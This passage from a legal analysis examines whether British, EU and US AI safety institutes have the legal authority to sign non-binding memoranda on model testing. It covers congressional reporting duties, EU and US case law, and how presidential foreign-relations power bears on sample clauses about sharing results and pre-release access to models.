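British ministers need no statute to sign a memorandum. They conduct foreign relations under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown still holds without a grant from Parliament. They can also do many things that any person can do, such as write letters, exchange information and make plans with others. In *New London College* (2013), a Supreme Court case about licensing colleges to sponsor foreign students, Lord Sumption accepted that the Crown has general administrative powers to carry on the ordinary business of government. A memorandum on testing methods or staff exchanges requires little more than these powers.

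AISI is part of DSIT and has no separate legal personality, so anything it signs is an act of the department. Under the principle the Court of Appeal set out in *Carltona* (1943), officials can normally exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. AISI's director could therefore sign a technical arrangement if the Secretary of State agreed. Ministers themselves signed the memoranda with the United States and Australia, which adds political weight but makes little legal difference.

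Ministers cannot use these powers to change domestic law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Miller* (2017), the case on who could start Britain's withdrawal from the EU. Signing clause C would therefore not require any developer to open its models. Clause A would not release AISI from its promises of confidentiality to developers, and a developer could sue if the institute broke one.

### Authority in the European Union

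The EU's Court of Justice has ruled three times on the limits of the European Commission's signing powers. The Commission lost two of the cases, including one about a text that everyone agreed was non-binding.

The first, *France v. Commission* (C-327/91), concerned a September 1991 agreement between the Commission and the US government on antitrust enforcement. The two sides were to notify each other of cases, exchange information and coordinate their investigations. France objected that the Commission had no power to conclude the agreement. The Commission replied that it was only an administrative agreement, and that if one side failed to perform, the other could only terminate it. It also pointed to its powers to enforce competition law inside the Community. In 1994 the Court held that the agreement was binding and that the treaties gave the power to conclude such agreements to the Council,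 in which the member states' governments sit. The Commission's internal enforcement powers did not change that. The Court annulled the Commission's act of concluding the agreement. As Galbraith and Zaring point out, the defect was entirely on the European side. The Council and the Commission approved the same agreement properly in 1995.

France lost the second case, *France v. Commission* (C-233/02). In 2002 the Commission had agreed on guidelines with American trade officials for consulting each other earlier when drafting technical rules for goods. The guidelines stated that the two sides intended to apply them voluntarily. The Court treated the parties' intention as decisive and found in 2004 that the guidelines were not binding, so the rules on concluding international agreements did not apply. But it warned that the Commission does not gain the power to adopt a measure merely because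 it is non-binding. The Commission must still respect the division of powers between the EU's institutions.

That warning was decisive in *Council v. Commission* (C-660/13). Switzerland had agreed in a non-binding memorandum of 2006 to contribute money to the EU's newer member states, and after Croatia joined in 2013 the two sides negotiated an addendum to cover it. The Council had authorized the negotiations, but the Commission signed the addendum without going back to the Council because it believed the treaties entrusted it with representing the EU abroad. In 2016 the Court annulled the decision to sign. It held that deciding whether a negotiated text still serves the EU's interests is policy-making, which the treaties give to the Council, even if the text matches the Council's negotiating instructions. The Court kept the addendum's effects in place until a valid decision could replace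 the annulled one, so Croatia did not lose the money.

All of this applies to the EU AI Office, because it is part of the Commission and can sign only in that capacity. Its powers over model developers under the AI Act do not let it conclude a binding agreement with CAISI, just as the Commission's antitrust powers did not let it conclude a binding agreement in 1991. If a non-binding memorandum sets policy, the Commission should obtain the Council's approval before signing, even if the Council has already approved the negotiations. Clause C would almost certainly need that approval, because the question of when governments should see new models is politically contested.

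The Court has not said how technical a text must be before the Commission's staff can sign it alone. The Commission uses "administrative arrangements" for cooperation between departments. Its digital directorate, which includes the AI Office, signed one on AI safety with Singapore's digital ministry in November 2024. Clause B could probably take the same form. Clause A has a further difficulty, because Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" that have confidentiality arrangements with it. CAISI and AISI are not regulators, so neither is likely to qualify.

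### What American agencies must report

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress only binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate as treaties. Congress passed the Act after finding that Presidents had made military base and assistance agreements without telling it. A 2022 amendment, in effect since September 2023, added "qualifying non-binding instruments." These are non-binding texts agreed with a foreign government, an international organization or another foreign entity that meet one of two conditions.

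One condition is that the text "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy. The factors listed in the Code of Federal Regulations include whether the text addresses a significant new initiative with another country or merely continues existing cooperation, whether it affects the rights or responsibilities of people in the United States, whether it has budgetary effects or requires changes in the law, and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. A technical text can qualify if it is important enough to the relationship between the two countries. The same test applies when an agency signs in its own name.

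A non-binding text also becomes reportable if the chair or senior minority member of either congressional foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee did this in April 2025 to obtain the arrangement under which El Salvador detained people whom the United States had removed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary sent Congress the diplomatic notes in the next month's report. Any of these four committee leaders could do the same with a memorandum that CAISI signs.

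The rules for binding and non-binding texts differ most before signature, as this table shows.

| Step | Binding agreement | Qualifying non-binding instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | The agency must consult the State Department, which tries to finish within 30 days, and may not negotiate or sign until it has | The agency should consult the department "as appropriate" but needs no authorization |
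| After signing | The agency sends the text to the department within 15 days | The same |
| Report to Congress | By the end of the month after signing, and again after entry into force | By the end of the month after signing, and again after the text becomes operative |
| Publication | Within 120 days of entry into force | Within 120 days of becoming operative |

If officials redrafted clause A as a treaty obligation, CAISI would have to clear it with the State Department before opening talks. CAISI could sign the non-binding version first and report it afterwards. Early consultation would still be wise, because the department also uses consultation to check that the wording is non-binding.

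The UK-US memorandum of April 2024 is a useful example for applying the test. It was technical, and its published summary contained no commitment of money and no requirement to change the law. But it began a new partnership with a close ally, and Raimondo, in her prepared remarks at the ceremony, called that partnership historic and the signing a major milestone in the history of AI safety. After those remarks, it would be hard to maintain that the text had no significance for foreign policy. If it did have such significance, the Commerce Department had until 16 April to send the text to the State Department, and Congress should have received it by the end of May and the public by 30 July.

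Among the sample clauses, C is the most likely to be reportable, since it concerns how American companies release their products. Under the regulation, routine information sharing for law enforcement does not by itself make an understanding significant, but there is no similar exemption for the model testing in clause A. Clause B by itself might be too technical to count. If the Network adopted it as part of its regular work and published it within 30 days, the State Department would probably not send it to Congress, because the regulation generally exempts what multilateral groups publish.

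The 120-day deadline for publication runs from the day a text becomes operative. The Technology Prosperity Deal memorandum has no fixed start date, so its deadline is uncertain. Drafters can make the deadline predictable by putting a start date in the text.

### The defense and intelligence exclusion

The Act does not cover non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and a letter from a committee chair cannot change that. The Congressional Research Service notes that some legal scholars suspect, based on empirical research, that this exclusion applies to a considerable number of instruments.

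Whether a text must be reported depends on whose authority the signatories used. The State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI, so a military subject does not by itself exempt a text. CAISI's arrangements are reportable in principle even when they concern cyberattacks or biological weapons, because CAISI acts under the Commerce Department's authorities. If an American intelligence agency, rather than CAISI, signed the same text with AISI, the Act would not require it to be reported to Congress. Britain and Canada already plan to pass sensitive AI reporting through intelligence channels, and as more of the institutes' work moves into those channels, less of it will fall under these rules.

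### Looking for AI instruments in the State Department's lists

That understanding on military AI is the clearest AI instrument in the department's published reports. The list of 30 January 2026 has twelve entries, mostly about health cooperation or the transfer of migrants to third countries, and none has AI in its title. The list covers texts from late November and December 2025, when the Network met in San Diego and changed its name, but it does not mention the Network. The exception for multilateral groups may explain why.

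*International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the texts and the legal authorities were spread across four web pages, with no way to search across them by country, agency or subject. In April 2026 the two pages for non-binding instruments held 54 files, sorted by month of publication, so a reader who does not know the month has to open them all.

The State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, according to GAO. Of these, 90 were late at one or both reporting points, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. The department's record was somewhat better for non-binding texts than for binding ones. A quarter of the non-binding texts reached Congress late. GAO estimated from a sample that the department had published all the non-binding texts it had to publish, 78 percent of them on time. For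 binding agreements, the estimates were 77 percent published and only 38 percent published on time.

These figures cover only the texts that agencies chose to submit. The department's monthly request asks agencies to reply if they have something to report, and the department treats no reply as nothing to report. GAO recommended asking agencies to confirm periodically that their submissions were complete, but the department rejected this as unreasonable. The department also does not ask agencies for the legal authority behind their non-binding texts, although its own regulation requires agencies to supply it. This explains the blanket reference to Article II. Even if CAISI had an excellent statutory basis for a memorandum, Congress would see only the standard paragraph.

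### Scrutiny in Britain and Spain

Britain has no equivalent of the 2022 amendment. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by objecting. But the Act defines a treaty as an agreement binding under international law, so it does not cover a memorandum of understanding.

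The practice behind the 2010 Act was broader than the Act itself. On 1 April 1924, the junior Foreign Office minister Arthur Ponsonby promised the Commons that the government would lay treaties in Parliament before ratifying them and would disclose other understandings that committed the nation to act in particular circumstances. Parliament wrote only the first promise into the Act. In 2022 the House of Lords International Agreements Committee criticized the government for putting its asylum scheme with Rwanda into a memorandum, which kept it out of the treaty procedure.

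The UK government gave Parliament and the public only a summary of the AI memorandum of April 2024. The summary does not show whether the memorandum has a disclaimer, a notice period or a rule for handling a partner's confidential information. Anyone can request the full text under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the government may refuse if disclosure would harm relations with another state and the public interest favors secrecy.

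Spain shows that a government can track such texts without putting each one to a vote. Law 25/2014 recognizes "non-normative international agreements," which contain statements of intent or political, technical or logistical commitments and create no international obligations. Ministries, agencies and regional governments can sign them within their own responsibilities. The signing body's legal service first gives an opinion on the nature of the text, and the foreign ministry keeps a register of the signed copies. Spain takes part in the Network only through the EU, but a Spanish AI agency that signed clause B with AISI would have to follow this procedure. The same procedure would suit Britain well, since it would at least require officials to consider the nature of each text and keep a copy where others could find it.

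### The case for and against more disclosure

Until recently nobody knew how many non-binding agreements the United States had made, because no part of the government collected them. The law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway built two databases for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), one of joint statements and communiqués and one of formal non-binding agreements. Together these hold more than three thousand texts, which is a minimum because they could count only what they could find. They also compared American practice with that of other democracies. They found that such agreements had become more common and that many of the most consequential recent American commitments took this form. They argued that the 2022 amendment had partly fixed the lack of records and that Congress should go further.

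The same three scholars had earlier found "systematic and consistent underreporting to Congress" of binding agreements, hundreds of which never reached Congress. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026) cites that work in support of the current rules. Anderson, an editor at Lawfare, a national security law publication that is suing the State Department, argues that deals on migrants, trade or minerals are harder to explain to the public without their texts and legal basis.

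The institutes also have a more specific reason to publish the memorandum. A developer deciding whether to give CAISI or AISI a model will want to know what the institutes say they will share with each other. If it cannot read the memorandum, it has to assume they will share everything or negotiate a stricter contract that limits what they can exchange.

However, the US government told the International Law Commission in 2025 that non-binding instruments are useful because they allow cooperation "with minimal procedural or other requirements." Each reporting duty reduces that advantage, and a foreign partner may speak less freely if its words will appear on an American website. Officials may also write less down. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Act expressly requires agencies to put oral binding agreements into writing, but has no such rule for non-binding ones. Two directors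 who settled clause A by telephone might therefore have nothing to report.

The burden on a small institute is modest, because CAISI would have to send only one text and a paragraph on its authority. The Act also exempts from publication texts that contain classified information or information that the law protects from disclosure, including trade secrets. That exemption may be too generous. A text includes its annexes and side letters, so read literally, the Act could let one confidential annex keep a whole memorandum off the website. It is better to leave developers' secrets out of the memorandum and handle them in the testing agreements.

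The Cato Institute (2026) argues that "transparency is not the same as consent" and that the Act does little to give Congress a say in what the President promises. That is correct, but it matters more for a memorandum with Iran than for one about benchmarks, because Congress can already control the institutes' cooperation through CAISI's budget and by passing the statute that CAISI lacks.

### How a defect comes to light and what follows

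An unreported understanding is most likely to surface when somebody else mentions it, such as when the foreign partner publishes a summary or a minister praises the deal in a speech. Lawfare's complaint lists more than a dozen agreements and instruments that officials had discussed or the press had reported but that were missing from the State Department's website. The 2022 amendment required a mechanism for State Department staff to report suspected violations, but GAO found in May 2026 that the department had not set one up.

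According to Anderson, the department stopped posting texts in July 2025, when it was dismissing many employees, and resumed only partially. This is a plaintiff's account, but it is consistent with GAO's better figures because GAO checked the website that month. By September 2026 the department had published statements of legal authority through July 2026, so it had at least partly caught up.

Lawfare filed its suit in March 2026. On 31 August Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington denied most of the department's motion to dismiss. He held that Lawfare had standing because the Act entitles the public to this information and Lawfare had plausibly alleged that it was not getting it. He also rejected staff shortages as a reason not to enforce the statutory deadlines. Some other courts require plaintiffs to show a further harm from the missing information, so they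 might not follow the ruling. If Lawfare wins, the likely remedy is an order to publish.

Such an order would not change the understandings themselves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a failure to follow the reporting rules does not affect the "status or effectiveness" of a non-binding instrument. CAISI and AISI could keep exchanging results under a memorandum that Congress had never seen. People who challenge an arrangement directly have had less success than Lawfare. In March 2026 a federal court dismissed a challenge to the non-binding arrangement with El Salvador, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. Department of State*. The plaintiffs had shown that they were injured and that the arrangement was a cause, but not that a ruling in their favor would repair the injury.

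Signing without authority has the most serious consequences in the EU. The Council and every member state can ask the Court of Justice to annul a Commission act without showing that it harmed them, though they normally have only two months to sue. If the AI Office signed a policy memorandum without the Council's approval and a government challenged it, the Court could annul the decision to sign. American and British partners would then be cooperating with an office that had no authority for its side of the arrangement. They can reduce that risk by asking the Commission before signature whether the Council has approved the text and, if not, why approval was unnecessary.

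In the US and Britain, a defect in authority is more likely to come to light when someone acts on the understanding. A developer might discover that CAISI had sent its confidential test results abroad, or an auditor might ask which appropriation paid for a joint exercise. The dispute would be about the disclosure or the spending, and the understanding would not be a defense for either.

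## Whether presidential foreign-relations power adds legal support

A US agency normally needs statutory authority to act. When it acts on an understanding with a foreign government, it may also be able to rely on the President's power over foreign relations. Galbraith and Zaring, two American law professors, argued in 2014 that courts should take this power into account when they review how agencies carry out informal foreign deals. They were writing mainly about regulators, whose deals often lead to binding rules for companies. Later Supreme Court decisions have weakened their argument, except on the President's control over agencies. For CAISI, the argument mostly supports cooperation that a statute already allows, and does not empower it to make developers hand over their models.

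### The objections to informal foreign deals

Regulators from different countries often negotiate in private and make compromises. After such talks, administrative law still requires American officials to stay within their statutes, consult the public before making a rule and treat individual companies fairly. A company that dislikes the deal can challenge it on any of these grounds.

The objection about statutes starts from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to make law. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may leave choices to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide those choices. The Supreme Court has applied this test leniently since the late 1930s. But delegating to an international body raises another worry, because American voters and officials can't control its members. Agencies also may not pass their statutory powers to outsiders unless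 Congress allows it.

The procedural objection is that a foreign deal may settle the content of a rule before the public sees it. When the Federal Reserve adopted the first Basel Accord on bank capital in 1989, it rejected some features that commenters had proposed because the Accord did not recognize them. Public comment becomes less useful as agencies reject proposals for that reason more often.

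Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, becomes an issue when an international body singles out companies. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, named 29 banks as important to the global financial system. Eight were American, and the Board told American regulators to raise those banks' capital requirements. A US court would normally expect some kind of hearing before the government imposed such a burden on a named company. If the Network published a list of dangerous models and a US agency attached legal consequences to it, the developer of a listed model could raise the same due process objection.

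### Four doctrines that could help

Galbraith and Zaring reply that foreign-relations law, and not only administrative law, applies to these deals. The President has wide power abroad but cannot exercise it alone, so diplomats and soldiers already act for him. On their view, bank supervisors and food inspectors also act for him when they deal with their foreign counterparts, so courts should give them the same latitude they give the President. That latitude comes from four doctrines.

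The President can do some things in foreign relations without a statute. When the United States recognized the Soviet government in 1933, President Roosevelt took over Soviet claims to property in America. The Supreme Court later held that this settlement overrode contrary state law, although neither the Senate nor Congress had approved it. Presidents have also required permits for cross-border pipelines, although no statute requires them. In *Garamendi* (2003), the Court held that a presidential policy overrode a state law, although no binding agreement expressly gave the policy priority.

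Under the second doctrine, courts tolerate broader delegations of power in foreign affairs. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a case about an American whom the State Department had refused permission to visit Cuba, the Court reasoned that Congress must write in broader terms about foreign affairs than about domestic ones. Galbraith and Zaring apply this reasoning to ICANN, the private corporation that manages internet domain names. The Commerce Department had come to share its supervision of ICANN with a committee attended by about fifty governments. The law professor Michael Froomkin had argued that leaving such an important resource to an independent corporation was an unconstitutional delegation. Galbraith and Zaring answer that the arrangement is easier to defend constitutionally because the United States adopted it for a foreign-policy reason, to calm other countries' fears of American dominance.

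Third, courts often defer to the executive's judgment on matters that affect other countries. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York upheld a State Department decision to exempt diplomats' residences from the city's property tax. The court said its deference was especially substantial because the statute dealt with reciprocity among nations. An agency carrying out a non-binding understanding could ask for the same added deference.

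The Administrative Procedure Act exempts foreign-affairs functions from notice-and-comment requirements, and a court deciding how much process a company is due can consider the government's interest in international cooperation. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed the President to suspend Americans' claims against Iran and send them to an international tribunal as part of the settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran.

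They expect all this to matter "only on the margin" in a close case about what a statute permits. An agency with clear statutory authority would win anyway, and one that Congress has told not to cooperate should usually lose.

### *Curtiss-Wright*, *Youngstown* and the scale of deference

The broadest statement of presidential power comes from *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had authorized Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had delegated too much power to the President. The Supreme Court rejected that defense. Although the decision did not require it, Justice George Sutherland also described the President as the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations, with a power that does not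 depend on an act of Congress.

Government lawyers have quoted that passage ever since. Harold Koh, a law professor who later became the State Department's chief lawyer, wrote in 1990 that they quoted it so often that it had become known as the "*Curtiss-Wright*, so I'm right" cite. Galbraith and Zaring acknowledge the criticism and answer that the executive and the courts have relied on the passage in practice. They argue that if courts keep the doctrines that give foreign affairs special treatment, they should apply them to informal deals too, but they do not defend the special treatment itself. This makes their argument easier to accept but leaves it vulnerable whenever the Supreme Court narrows one of the doctrines.

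In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem record "Israel" as their place of birth in their passports. The State Department had refused to follow it, and the Court sided with the President because he alone has the power to recognize foreign states and governments. But the majority declined to accept the much wider power over diplomacy that the government claimed under *Curtiss-Wright* (1936). It said that the earlier case concerned action Congress had authorized, so the passage calling the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations was unnecessary to the result. It also said that the executive remains subject to the ordinary checks of Congress in foreign affairs. The decision is very strong support for the President's power over recognition and negotiation, which the Court also described as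 his, but it gives an agency little support for anything else.

The usual framework for relating the President's power to that of Congress comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court held the seizure unlawful. In a concurring opinion that later courts have treated as the leading one, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject. Galbraith and Zaring attach a level of deference to each of his categories:

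| What Congress has done | Jackson on the President's power | Galbraith and Zaring on deference to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | Greatest, because he has his own power and whatever Congress can give him | Nearly absolute |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, because he and Congress may share authority | Strong |
| Opposed it | At its "lowest ebb": only his own powers, minus those of Congress over the subject | Weak |

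Their example of the lowest category comes from banking. The Basel Committee's rules after the financial crisis relied heavily on credit ratings, but in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 Congress had told American regulators to find alternatives. They accept that the statute must prevail and that the president's foreign-relations power would not change this.

The scale is sensible at its two ends but harder to defend in the middle. Jackson thought the outcome there would depend on events and practical needs, whereas the scale starts with a strong presumption for the agency. Courts would also defer considerably to the agency's own view of which category it is in, so an agency could gain more deference by reading congressional silence as approval.

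### From negotiating a deal to carrying it out

Hardly anyone disputes that the President's officials may talk to foreign governments and write down joint plans. *Youngstown* shows that the President has much less power to carry out a plan at home, where it can affect people who took no part in it. Truman had a serious foreign-policy reason to keep steel production going, but he still could not take private property without authority from Congress. Justice Jackson's concurrence distinguished presidential power used against the outside world from the same power used on Americans.

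Galbraith and Zaring partly accept that line. In a footnote, they suggest that an agency can probably negotiate for a position that contradicts its own statute, but would have to wait for Congress before implementing the result. So even on a generous view of presidential power, CAISI could discuss compulsory access to models with AISI, but would not gain the power to impose it.

The strongest examples of presidential agreements with direct domestic effects are settlements of claims against other countries. In these settlements, the President relies on a practice that goes back to the early republic and deals with disputes that are already international. In *Medellín* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to extend this power to enforcing an international judgment against a U.S. state. In the tariff case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it called *Dames & Moore*, its decision on the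 Iran settlement, "exceedingly narrow," in a part of the opinion that six Justices joined. A testing arrangement between two institutes settles no claims, so these cases give it little legal support.

### From the President to a technical agency

The other step is to show that the President's power reaches officials far from the White House. Cross-border pipeline permits are useful evidence because the State Department issues them on the President's behalf. In 2009, two federal district courts held that the department did not have to comply with the national environmental review law when issuing these permits, because they were presidential acts. A third court applied that law in 2010 without discussing foreign relations. Even the two favorable rulings depended on an executive order that delegated this particular task to the State Department.

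In 2011, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy met Chinese officials even though Congress had barred the office from spending money on cooperation with China. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not constitutionally stop him from conducting diplomacy for the President, but GAO concluded that the office had broken the spending law. The Justice Department's advice shows that executive-branch lawyers think diplomatic power can pass to scientists, though that office, unlike NIST, is part of the President's own staff.

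Galbraith and Zaring support the extension with the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the Constitution places all executive power under the President. They go further than most of the theory's supporters by including independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders the President could not freely dismiss. It is hard to treat officials as the President's agents if he has little control over them. Zaring's later post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Financial Reform's Internationalism*, makes this problem clearer by arguing that Congress had authorized largely independent regulators to make international financial rules outside the control of the President and the Secretary of State. If so, the legal support for the best-developed regulatory networks comes more from Congress than from the President.

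The Supreme Court has since removed much of the awkwardness. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without citing any of the causes the statute required. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that this protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the President needs subordinates because nobody can execute the laws alone, and that he must be able to remove those he can no longer answer for. The Court left the Federal Reserve's position open. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, it ruled only that the administration had not allowed a Fed official to argue her case.

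*Slaughter* supports the claim that officials act for the President, but it does not establish that they share all his powers, because the Court decided who may dismiss an officer, and an officer's powers over the public still come from statutes. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), on whether the Environmental Protection Agency could decline to regulate greenhouse gases, the Court held that the President's broad authority in foreign affairs does not extend to refusing to execute domestic laws.

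The ruling changes little for CAISI, which has no statutory independence and, as part of the Commerce Department, was already subject to direction from the Secretary and the President. To rely on presidential power, CAISI would need a document in which the President gives it a diplomatic task. In 2012 President Obama issued an executive order encouraging regulators to cooperate with their foreign counterparts, which Galbraith and Zaring cite as a personal endorsement. But a general endorsement is weaker evidence than a specific assignment, and a later President can withdraw either.

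### Delegation after the tariff case

Curtis Bradley, a foreign-relations scholar, objected in 2003 that international institutions are not accountable to any part of the American government. He proposed that their decisions have no domestic effect until Congress acts on them. Julian Ku, a law professor, argued in 2006 that the President and Congress, not the courts, should decide whether to enforce the judgments of international tribunals.

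Galbraith and Zaring answer Bradley partly with history. The United States has sent disputes to international bodies since the Jay Treaty with Britain in the 1790s, and opponents of that treaty failed to persuade the country that this was unconstitutional. Galbraith and Zaring also find a compromise in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), under which an agency may nearly always follow an international consensus, as long as domestic law leaves it free not to. This satisfies the formal objection, and it fits Ku's position quite well, because the executive still decides. It is less convincing on accountability, because a regulator that has spent years negotiating a standard is unlikely to abandon it afterwards.

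Bradley's objection hardly applies to the AI institutes at present, because the Network cannot issue decisions that bind its members. It would matter more if Congress required developers to follow whatever testing method the Network later adopted.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers argued that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission too much freedom to set the charges that pay for telephone and internet service in poor and rural areas. They also objected that a private company calculated the amounts. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three, holding that Congress had given enough guidance and that the company only advised the Commission, which made the final decision. By analogy, an agency should be able to take advice from an international network if it makes the final decision itself. The program was domestic, so the majority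 did not have to decide whether a more lenient rule applies to delegations in foreign affairs.

Justice Kavanaugh addressed that question in a concurring opinion, and it divided the Justices in the tariff case. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the President to "regulate" importation during an emergency. The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this authority did not include imposing tariffs. One issue was whether foreign affairs should be exempt from the major questions doctrine, as the government argued. Under that doctrine, an official who claims extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress.

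Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, refused to make a foreign-affairs exception to the major questions doctrine for tariffs. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone in peacetime, so tariffs' effects abroad do not make Congress more likely to delegate that power in vague language. He expressly did not address other powers that affect foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not rely on the doctrine because they thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. He wrote that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute and that Congress usually wants to give the President flexibility in that area. He relied on *Curtiss-Wright* and on a passage about broad delegation in external affairs from Justice Robert Jackson's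 *Youngstown* opinion.

There is therefore no majority for or against a general foreign-affairs exception. Roberts's reasoning suggests that much will depend on whether the executive is using the President's own power or one that belongs to Congress. The President has some authority over exchanges with allied governments, so courts might read a statute on that subject broadly. Regulating what American companies sell to the public falls mainly within Congress's power over commerce, and courts would probably be much less receptive to an agency that claimed to find that authority in vague statutory language.

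Kavanaugh's position is the best modern support for Galbraith and Zaring on delegation, but he accepted that Congress can write foreign-affairs statutes narrowly and that courts must then enforce the limits. His argument was about how to read broad words in a law giving the President power over foreign commerce. A technical agency's statute on measurement and voluntary standards doesn't contain such words.

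### Deference after *Loper Bright*

In 2013, before the recent cases, the law professor Ingrid Wuerth described the Supreme Court's deference in foreign affairs as a "doctrinal mess". The Court deferred in some cases and not in others, and she thought it was becoming more wary of deferring. Galbraith and Zaring conceded that courts are unpredictable but argued that deference persists, particularly in the lower courts, so an agency is better off presenting its actions as foreign affairs.

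The proposal was mostly to increase the deference agencies already received. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so a foreign-relations purpose could make a doubtful reading look reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if it is expert and consistent, but they can't accept it merely because the statute is unclear.

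*Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act and did not decide how much weight courts should give the executive on foreign relations. Older rules, such as the respect courts give to the executive's reading of treaties, may survive. The Court also recognized that Congress can give an agency discretion expressly, or by using flexible words such as "appropriate." The diplomats' tax case would probably come out the same way, because the appeals court found that Congress had expressly given the State Department authority to interpret the law. But an agency that has only an ambiguous statute and a foreign memorandum is in a much weaker position than it would have been in 2014.

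In their 2014 article, Galbraith and Zaring imagined that the US had made a non-binding pledge to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 17 percent, and that the Environmental Protection Agency took the pledge into account in choosing the "best system of emission reduction" for new power plants. They thought a court could go either way under ordinary administrative law, and that the foreign-policy purpose might decide the case in the agency's favor. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court read the same phrase narrowly and refused to find in it a power to push the whole country away from coal. The decision doesn't directly refute Galbraith and Zaring, because their hypothetical rule was more modest and the case did not depend on an international pledge. But it makes it harder to believe that an informal promise abroad would persuade the present Court to read a regulatory statute more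 broadly.

They also answered readers who distrusted executive power after the war on terror, arguing that deference to informal deals would encourage cooperation between countries and discourage unilateral action. That is a reason to welcome deference under a President who wants to cooperate, but a court that defers to a President's decision to share test results with Britain has just as much reason to defer when he or his successor orders CAISI to stop sharing them.

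### CAISI and the sample clauses

CAISI's best authority remains section 272, which covers "necessary and appropriate" actions. After *Loper Bright*, the word "appropriate" helps because it suggests that Congress meant to leave some discretion. But that discretion covers how NIST, a non-regulatory agency, does its work, and does not give it the power to regulate.

Clause B, the common testing method, is in Jackson's first category because section 272 covers it, so deference on the Galbraith and Zaring scale would be nearly absolute. CAISI is unlikely to need that deference, since a developer that disliked the method would struggle to show the injury a federal court requires to hear a case.

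Under clause A, which covers the sharing of results within 14 days, results that contain no secrets are also in the first category, under the general power to cooperate. Sharing a developer's confidential information requires legal authorization under the Trade Secrets Act. A government lawyer might argue that the President's foreign-relations power provides it, but *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) is a serious obstacle. Chrysler had sued to stop the release of reports it had filed as a government contractor, and the Court held that a regulation can authorize disclosure under the Act only if it rests on a grant of legislative power from Congress. The case was domestic, so the foreign-relations argument is not impossible, but an employee who relied on it would risk prosecution. The developer's consent is a far safer basis for sharing confidential results.

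Presidential power adds most to clause A when the results are classified. The Supreme Court recognized in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the President's authority to control national security information comes primarily from the Constitution. The President can therefore set the rules under which officials share classified test results with Britain, and a memorandum could refer to those rules. Congress has imposed separate limits on data about nuclear weapons, which could affect tests of whether a model gives useful help in designing them. The President's authority also wouldn't cancel any contractual promise of confidentiality CAISI had made to the developer.

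The case for relying on presidential power is weakest for Clause C, where a drafter might most want its help. Congress has not authorized CAISI to demand models before release, but it has not forbidden the government to ask for them, so a voluntary request raises no difficulty. A compulsory demand would fall in the middle category, where Galbraith and Zaring recommend strong deference. But deference helps an agency interpret a power it already has, and Congress has given CAISI no such power here. An order to a developer would also use presidential authority against a domestic private company, as in *Youngstown*. The failure of the 2024 bills that would have given a testing center its own statute adds little, since Congress never voted on a requirement for early access.

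Executive Order 14409 makes the argument even harder to make, because CAISI could hardly claim to be carrying out presidential policy if it imposed the kind of mandatory scheme that the order disclaims. If AISI asked CAISI to enforce clause C, CAISI's instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation would be a reason to refuse.

Export controls, which another part of the Commerce Department administers, would be different. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to protect national security and foreign policy, and recognized in the Act that controls work best when several countries apply them. If the department restricted the export of a model partly because Britain had agreed to do the same, its lawyers could rely on both a broad statute and the President's role in foreign relations. The restriction would fall in the highest category of the scale. But it would not create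 a general duty to submit models for testing, and it might not cover a developer that released a model only to American users.

### The British limit

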